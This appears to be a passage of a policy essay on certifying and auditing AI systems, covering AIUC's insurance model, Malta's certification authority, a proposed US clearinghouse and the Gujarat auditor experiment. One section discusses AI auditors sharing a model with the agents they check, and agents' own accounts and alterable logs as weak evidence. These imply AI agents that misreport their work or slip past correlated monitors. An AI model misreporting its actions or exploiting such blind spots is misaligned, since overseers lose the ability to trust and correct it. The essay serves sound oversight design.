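The supply of auditors has also grown. AIUC had approved one firm by February 2026. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced its full approval on 4 November, and BSI now audits operational controls for AIUC-1. Both also certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. Neither certificate has a long record. The US accreditation body ANAB first accredited a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba.

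### Boilers, electrical goods and the case for an insurer

AIUC's founders respond to the charge of conflicting interests by arguing that careless certification would hurt their own insurance business through losses on certified agents. An ordinary certifier earns its fee whether or not the product later fails, but an insurer that has to pay for the failure should want to find the fault beforehand.

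The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, insured steam boilers, which often exploded at the time, and sent its own inspectors to examine them. An inspector who overlooked a cracked plate could cost the company a claim. By contrast, Underwriters Laboratories, founded in Chicago in 1894, tested electrical products but didn't sell insurance. Fire insurers paid for the tests, and many competing insurers could use the results.

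AIUC looks more like the boiler company, but Mindgard reports that it is not a licensed insurer. It designs the policies, sets the price and commits a licensed partner to the cover, and the partner pays the claims. The publicly named partner is Beazley. AIUC earns a commission on the premiums and possibly another when claims are low.

### Where the insurer's incentive stops

A hypothetical example shows how far the theory holds. Suppose an insurer covers an AI agent for up to $50 million per incident, and each of three safeguards would cost $40,000 a year. The first would cut the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 2% to 1%. The second would cut the yearly chance of a $200 million loss from 0.1% to 0.05%. The third would leave that chance at 0.1% but limit the loss to $60 million.

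| Safeguard | Expected harm avoided per year | Expected saving for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of a $10 million loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Halve the chance of a $200 million loss | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Reduce a $200 million loss to $60 million | $140,000 | $0 |

All three safeguards are worth their cost to society, but only the first is worth it to the insurer. In the second case, the insurer pays at most $50 million of the $200 million loss, so it counts only a quarter of the benefit. In the third, it pays $50 million with or without the safeguard, so the safeguard saves it nothing. Others, perhaps the vendor's customers, bear the rest of the loss. The $200 million figure comes from AIUC. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company has raised $40 million and describes its premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage.

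AIUC's incentive is weaker than the insurer's even for small losses. If its extra commission were 10% of the insurer's savings on claims, the first safeguard would bring AIUC $10,000, which is less than the test costs. AIUC would still have reasons to be careful, since an insurer that keeps losing money will end the partnership. But the insurer, which has the most to lose, does not issue the certificates.

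The incentive almost disappears when the vendor doesn't buy a policy. Certification and insurance are separate purchases, so an agent can be certified without being insured. AIUC then has only its reputation at stake, like any other certifier. Buyers should therefore ask whether the particular agent is insured, and for how much.

Insurance also works only for harm that leads to a claim. A customer who loses $5,000 because of an agent's mistake will probably complain, but a job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects may never find out.

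### What insurers cover in 2026

By June 2025 some insurers had begun to cover losses from faulty AI tools such as customer-service chatbots, according to the Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025). In September 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, as part of a series of changes it had announced in June (Recamara, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*, 2026). Explicit wording helps because many older policies don't mention AI, and the insurer and policyholder may discover only after a loss that they read the policy differently.

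Other insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. A business whose insurer adopts them may need a separate AI policy, which would bring customers to companies like AIUC.

One reason for caution is that many AI systems can fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 agents, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If they fail independently, the insurer can expect about two claims a year, totaling $20 million. If all 100 use the same language model and a new attack works on it, the insurer could face $1 billion in claims in a week. By contrast, boilers in different towns rarely exploded together, and insurers could calculate premiums from years of accidents.

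### Grading an auditor's independence

An audit that uses AI to test AI can fail for the same reason if both systems share a model. ISO/IEC 42006 regulates who pays and who advises whom, but an auditor could follow all its impartiality rules and still use a testing tool built on the client's own language model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales.

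The first scale concerns who controls the auditor. Self-review gets 0, a second team under the same management gets 1, and a separate organisation that the client pays gets 2. To get 3, an auditor must be appointed and paid by someone other than the client and have enforceable rights of access. Most outside auditors of AI would therefore get 2, including ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, even if they carefully avoid giving advice.

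The second scale covers the components that the auditor's AI shares with the client's, such as the language model, safety filters or hosting. An AI auditor that uses the same model gets 0. A person who repeats an important check by hand shares none of these components and gets the top grade for that check.

The last scale measures whether anyone could have altered the evidence. An agent's own account of what it did gets 0. Logs get 1 if the agent can't change them but its provider can. They get 2 if outsiders have witnessed them, so that later changes would be detectable. The top grade requires technology that prevents the system's operator from inventing the record.

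The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit by a well-paid outside firm with its own AI tools gets only a 1 if the firm relies on the provider's logs. This rule is harsh, but it prevents a strong score on one scale from hiding a fatal weakness on another, and readers can still see all three scores.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate the effect of a shared model. Suppose an agent and an AI auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault only 1% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time, and if they always make the same mistakes, the figure is 10% and the auditor adds nothing. More auditors of the same kind help surprisingly little. With *n* auditors and a correlation of ρ between them, the number of truly independent opinions is

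*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between auditors is 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two. One auditor built on a different model can be more useful than all of them.

One mathematical model represents a conventional internal audit of an agent, which uses a human team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs. In the model, the audit finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure does not come from real audits. It assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, and that the internal team reports a fault 60% of the time. The modelled audit also detects nothing in half the classes of fault, and this result does not depend on those two percentages.

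The grades cover only independence and tampering. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces "well-attested irrelevance". A genuine log can also be incomplete, so they want auditors to state separately what each important record covers and leaves out.

Certifiers could adopt the second scale quickly, because it mostly requires disclosure. AIUC could state on each certificate which language model its testing tools use and which one the agent uses. Ghanem and Al-Bander would treat an undisclosed model as a shared one, which would give vendors and testers a good reason to disclose their models.

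## One public body: Malta's authority and a proposed US clearinghouse

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority is a public body that sets requirements, approves auditors and issues certificates, as the private company AIUC does. Malta created it in 2018, at first mainly to certify blockchain systems, and in October 2019 it published plans to certify AI systems too. The Authority described this as the world's first national AI certification programme. Applying is voluntary for developers unless another regulator requires it.

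The Authority doesn't have to compete for clients, but Malta kept the "auditee pays" arrangement, in which the applicant chooses and pays its auditor. Under a US proposal from September 2026, a federal body would choose the auditor instead. An experiment with factories in India suggests this could make auditors report much more honestly.

### An application in Malta

Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019), a consultation draft, contains the procedure. Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, describe much the same steps. Three of the six authors ran the Authority and two worked for KPMG in Malta, so theirs is an insiders' account. If the developer of a credit-scoring model wanted a certificate, it would go through five steps:

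1. The developer applies, pays the first part of the fee and submits a "blueprint" covering the model's purpose, data, algorithms, accuracy, limitations and response to unexpected inputs. Anyone who owns more than 25% of the company fills in a questionnaire about their fitness. The developer also appoints a registered "technical administrator", who must be able to intervene in the system.
2. The Authority examines the people and the plans. If it is satisfied, it sends a Letter of Intent, which may list problems that the developer has to solve first.
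3. The developer picks an auditor from the Authority's public register. The Authority checks that this auditor is competent to examine this particular system, and only then lets the audit begin.
4. The auditor compares the code with the blueprint and examines how the developer builds and runs the model. The report is due within three months.
5. The developer forwards the report with the rest of the fee. If the Authority accepts it, the developer gets a two-year certificate, which it must display to users.

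A model that has been in use for at least six months gets a fuller audit, which also covers live data and operations. A newer model gets this fuller audit about six months after launch. Both then need one every year.

The third step is a strength. California will also vet auditors, but Malta's Authority vets them again for each system, so a firm that knows blockchain can't go on to audit credit models without being vetted again.

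Ellul and colleagues also describe two technical requirements. A "harness" monitors the system's inputs and outputs and reacts when they go outside the limits stated in the blueprint. A separate "forensic node" records what the system did and, where possible, why. If the blueprint had limited the credit model to branch customers, the harness could have flagged the lender's first website applicants on the day the site opened.

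The technical administrator can stop the model and restore an older version, for example if it has begun to discriminate. If the administrator has no good reason for failing to act, the Authority can step in. The Authority is therefore partly responsible for managing risk, and it may have to intervene in a system it has certified.

The draft is unclear about retraining, the change a credit model needs most often. It counts new data and training sets as "material changes", but its lists of changes that developers must report or get approved in advance mention only software, users' rights and the people in charge. A developer could conclude that it may retrain the model without telling anyone. Ellul and colleagues, by contrast, expect a follow-up audit after every material change.

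### What became of Malta's scheme

Ellul and colleagues defend the voluntary design by arguing that governments should regulate activities such as lending, whatever technology a lender uses. Regulators for each field can then require an audit where they see a need. Malta's financial regulator required audits for cryptocurrency businesses, and its health authority required one for the national COVID-19 tracing app.

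The Malta Independent's *BDO Malta granted Systems Auditor licence by the MDIA* (2019) reported that businesses applying for a licence under the country's virtual-assets law had to have these audits. The auditors could therefore find paying clients even if no AI developer hired them. The Authority went on to approve at least five auditors, according to Business Today's *Malta Digital Innovation Authority certifies fifth systems auditor for innovative technologies*.

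The AI certificate has become less prominent. Mondaq's *Chambers Global Practice Guide Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) reports that the Authority issued guidelines in 2022 for a "sandbox", where developers can test and correct a system early. The current list of what the Authority grants, Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Recognitions*, includes the sandbox, registered auditors and a framework for assessing technology at graded levels. It doesn't mention the AI certificate by name or give the number of certificates issued. The Authority still had the power to certify in 2023, since the Malta Digital Innovation Authority cites regulations from that year that set the fees for certification.

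The Authority seems to have moved from one demanding certificate towards lighter, graded checks and help during development, which may suit small companies better. But the scheme is poor evidence that a single public body works well, because judging how strict a certifier is requires knowing how many applicants it accepted, refused and later suspended. High-risk systems will also need the conformity assessment in the EU's AI Act, which a Maltese certificate does not replace.

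### A US body that would choose the auditor

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists on 28 September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh object that claims about AI safety still depend on tests by the developers themselves or by firms the developers select. They propose a federal clearinghouse to act as an intermediary between developers and auditing firms. It would oversee the firms, accredit those that meet minimum standards, and assign auditors to audits. Fees from AI companies that opt in would pay for the work.

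Under this plan, a developer that wanted an audit would pay into a common fund and accept the auditor it was assigned. Since developers would not award the contracts, an auditor would not lose the next one for reporting unfavorable findings.

Other US plans leave the choice of auditor to the developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors. Connecticut has a pilot in which the state may approve up to five auditors. Developers would typically select and pay the auditor under such schemes, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The institute would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer has its own money at risk.

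The biggest weakness of the clearinghouse plan is that it is opt-in, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out, as it can in California. Some might join anyway. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic supports licensing evaluators and paying them from a pool, with safeguards to keep developers from shopping for a lenient one. But the developers most willing to accept an auditor they did not choose probably need auditing least.

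### The audit overseer as a model

The memo partly follows the example of company auditing. In the early 2000s the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* uses the case as a warning, because Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

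The PCAOB is a private non-profit under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Any firm that audits a company listed in the US must register with the PCAOB. It writes auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and others at least every three years, and can fine firms or bar them from this work. Listed companies and brokers must fund the PCAOB through a yearly fee, so it loses no income by being strict. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget.

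| | Malta's Authority | PCAOB | Proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers that apply, or that another regulator sends | All auditors of US-listed companies | Developers that opt in |
| Who approves auditors | The Authority | The PCAOB | The clearinghouse |
| Who picks the auditor for a job | The applicant | The audited company | The clearinghouse |
| Who pays the auditor | The applicant | The audited company | A fund financed by industry fees |
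| Who issues a certificate | The Authority | Nobody; the auditor signs an opinion | The four recommendations include none |

The clearinghouse would therefore do something that Congress never asked the PCAOB to do. The reforms after Enron restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a client, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

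The PCAOB is well regarded among people who design AI oversight. *Financial Assurance*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency (NTIA), calls the system of private standards under public supervision relatively effective and notes suggestions for similar boards in AI. Brundage and colleagues would add tiered accreditation with endorsements for specialities, which would help a clearinghouse avoid assigning a cybersecurity firm to judge tests for biological weapons.

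Inspections can also be corrupted. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which gave its partners a chance to revise their files first. The firm paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case in 2019. A clearinghouse would hold similar confidential information, and AI auditors, developers and public agencies already recruit from the same small group of specialists.

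The PCAOB's political position is weaker than its design suggests. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have closed the board and moved its work into the SEC. The plan failed only because the Senate's rules kept it out of the bill. The Supreme Court later ruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. As of 2026, the president can therefore put pressure on the board's members through the SEC, which has the power to dismiss them.

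Garcia and Siegel Singh cite the same ruling as a reason to rely on private auditors under federal oversight. The auditors would be harder to dismiss than officials. But whoever ran the clearinghouse would choose the auditors, so an administration that favoured one developer could try to influence which auditor that developer got.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Economists have tested the central idea, that auditors report more honestly when the organisation they audit doesn't choose or pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, for two years for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

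Since 1996, Gujarat had required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. The rules included many of the safeguards that lawmakers now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification.

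These safeguards did not work. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator did little with the reports because it didn't believe them.

The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

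- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

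The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the colleges secretly rechecked a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare honesty between the two groups.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

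The same audit firm reported more truthfully when a plant could not choose or pay it. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and the result held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This is modest compared with the differences between plants, but the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants also risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit.

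### What the experiment can't separate

All the plants under the new rules got random assignment, the central fund, the rechecks and the bonus together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence, though not from randomisation, that the bonus helped in the second year.

They also think the parts depend on each other. If auditors earn more but nobody rechecks their work, a plant can still bribe them. If someone rechecks the work but plants choose their auditors, auditors can still win business through a reputation for leniency. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover an honest audit.

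The clearinghouse memo's main recommendations include assignment and common funding, but not random rechecks or pay for accuracy. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that a clearinghouse should add at least the rechecks, because researchers have tested these four measures only as a package.

Another difference is that the researchers raised the central fund themselves, whereas AI companies would finance the clearinghouse. That shouldn't matter much if the fee is compulsory and doesn't depend on what the auditor finds, but it matters more if companies can leave after a bad report.

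Another warning is that the new system made the submitted reports more honest but did not bring in more of them. Although the law required a report, about 30% of the plants under the new rules filed none in either year, a rate not clearly different from that of the other plants.

### From smoke to software

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. AI differs in several ways, most importantly in measurement. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results, which can be compared with a legal limit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) stresses how hard it is to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

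Paying for accuracy could therefore backfire. Suppose one auditor spends three months on a model and finds a way to make it help with a cyberattack, and a second team repeats the work in two weeks and finds nothing. A Gujarat-style formula would count the difference as the first auditor's error and cut the fee, so auditors would learn to report only what another team was likely to find.

The small number of frontier developers is a further problem. If ten developers each have one audit a year and the clearinghouse rechecks each audit with a 20% chance, it will recheck none in about one year in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A lenient auditor with one client would wait an average of five years for a recheck. The clearinghouse would therefore have to recheck nearly every audit, at least in part. Assigning auditors at random also does little to ensure independence when only three or four organisations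 can do the work and some already advise the developer or its rivals.

The Gujarat rules suit ordinary AI systems better, because a second auditor can recalculate a credit model's default rate or a hiring tool's impact ratio from the same records. New York's bias audits would be a good place to try all the rules together. The city could assign auditors from a list, pay them from a fee on employers that use the tools, and have someone repeat a fifth of the calculations. It has enough employers for random rechecks to deter bad audits, and a recheck would quickly expose an audit based on random scores.

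The regulator's powers may be the hardest part to copy. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and the researchers linked its inspections over four years to 4,269 warnings and penalties. An honest report on an AI developer will change less if no authority can act on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that the federal government examine developers itself and have the sole power to impose binding consequences. Under the proposal, accredited private auditors could supplement the government's work.

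### Leases, revenue and safety in one agency

The US Minerals Management Service, an agency of the Interior Department, is a warning against giving one public body too many jobs. It leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the companies' rigs for safety. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

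The presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported in January 2011 that the agency had come to put revenue ahead of safety. Leasing raised billions of dollars a year, which pleased Congress and the White House, while strict inspections mostly led to delays and complaints. The department's inspector general had also found that one inspector examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with the company.

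The agency also lacked expertise. Before the explosion, the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them that the well was not sealed. The agency's rules neither required this test nor explained how to do it. Four days before the accident, BP asked to change its procedure for temporarily closing the well, and the agency approved the change the same day.

In May 2010 the interior secretary ordered the agency split into three, and by October 2011 separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue. This removed the direct conflict between income and inspections, but giving inspectors the knowledge to question an oil company's engineers still required money and training.

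The danger for an AI body depends on which jobs it combines. At the offshore agency, safety competed with revenue and the growth of the industry. Malta's Authority has a milder version of this conflict, since its stated aims include "actively fostering, promoting, and facilitating" innovative technology. An official who refuses a certificate to a promising local company is working against that aim.

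Opt-in fees could create a similar conflict for the clearinghouse, even though it would not promote AI. If one large developer paid a third of the fees and threatened to leave, the clearinghouse would have a reason to assign it a more lenient auditor. A compulsory fee like the PCAOB's would remove most of that pressure. Accrediting auditors and assigning them conflict much less with each other, because both work better when the auditors are good.

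### Defending one's own certificates

If a system that Malta's Authority had certified turned out to discriminate, the Authority would have to ask whether it had misread the blueprint, approved the wrong auditor or accepted a poor report. It would have made all three decisions itself, so it would have a reason to defend them. A clearinghouse that issued no certificates would have fewer decisions to defend, but it would still have accredited the auditor and chosen it for the audit.

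The usual reply is that an institution can separate its staff without splitting into two bodies. US federal agencies have long done this in formal cases, where officials who investigate a company are not allowed to help decide the outcome.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes a single body that would both write and enforce rules for the largest AI developers. It would be modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates brokers under the SEC's supervision and is funded by them. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have called for something similar, and Thomas cites a Bloomberg report from July that the treasury secretary had helped develop such a plan.

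In Thomas's design, technical staff would write the tests and separate enforcement staff would audit the developers. A developer could appeal a finding to the body's board, then to a supervising government agency and finally to a federal court. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, and only the board could remove them. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to withhold funding.

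He argues that the companies would want the rules enforced because each wants its rivals examined. This is plausible when a rule burdens one company more than another. It is less convincing when a rule, such as a long test before every release, would slow them all equally, because they would all prefer to weaken it. In that case, the independent majority and the supervisor's power to write a rule itself would matter most.

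Separate staff can probably deal with conflicts over a single case. An enforcement officer who never worked on a test has little reason to hide its faults, and an outside appeal lets the developer challenge a defensive board. But the right to appeal doesn't help the public when the body is too lenient, because a developer won't appeal against a favourable decision. Someone else, such as the supervising agency or an inspector general, would need the right to reopen it.

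Separating staff within one body works less well when its leaders have to pursue two conflicting goals. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It separated its regulatory staff in 1961, but both sides still answered to the same commissioners, and in 1974 Congress decided to abolish the commission and give safety regulation to a new agency. Malta could keep its scheme in one institution and have one group of staff approve auditors and another decide on certificates, but it would do better to move the promotion of technology to another body.
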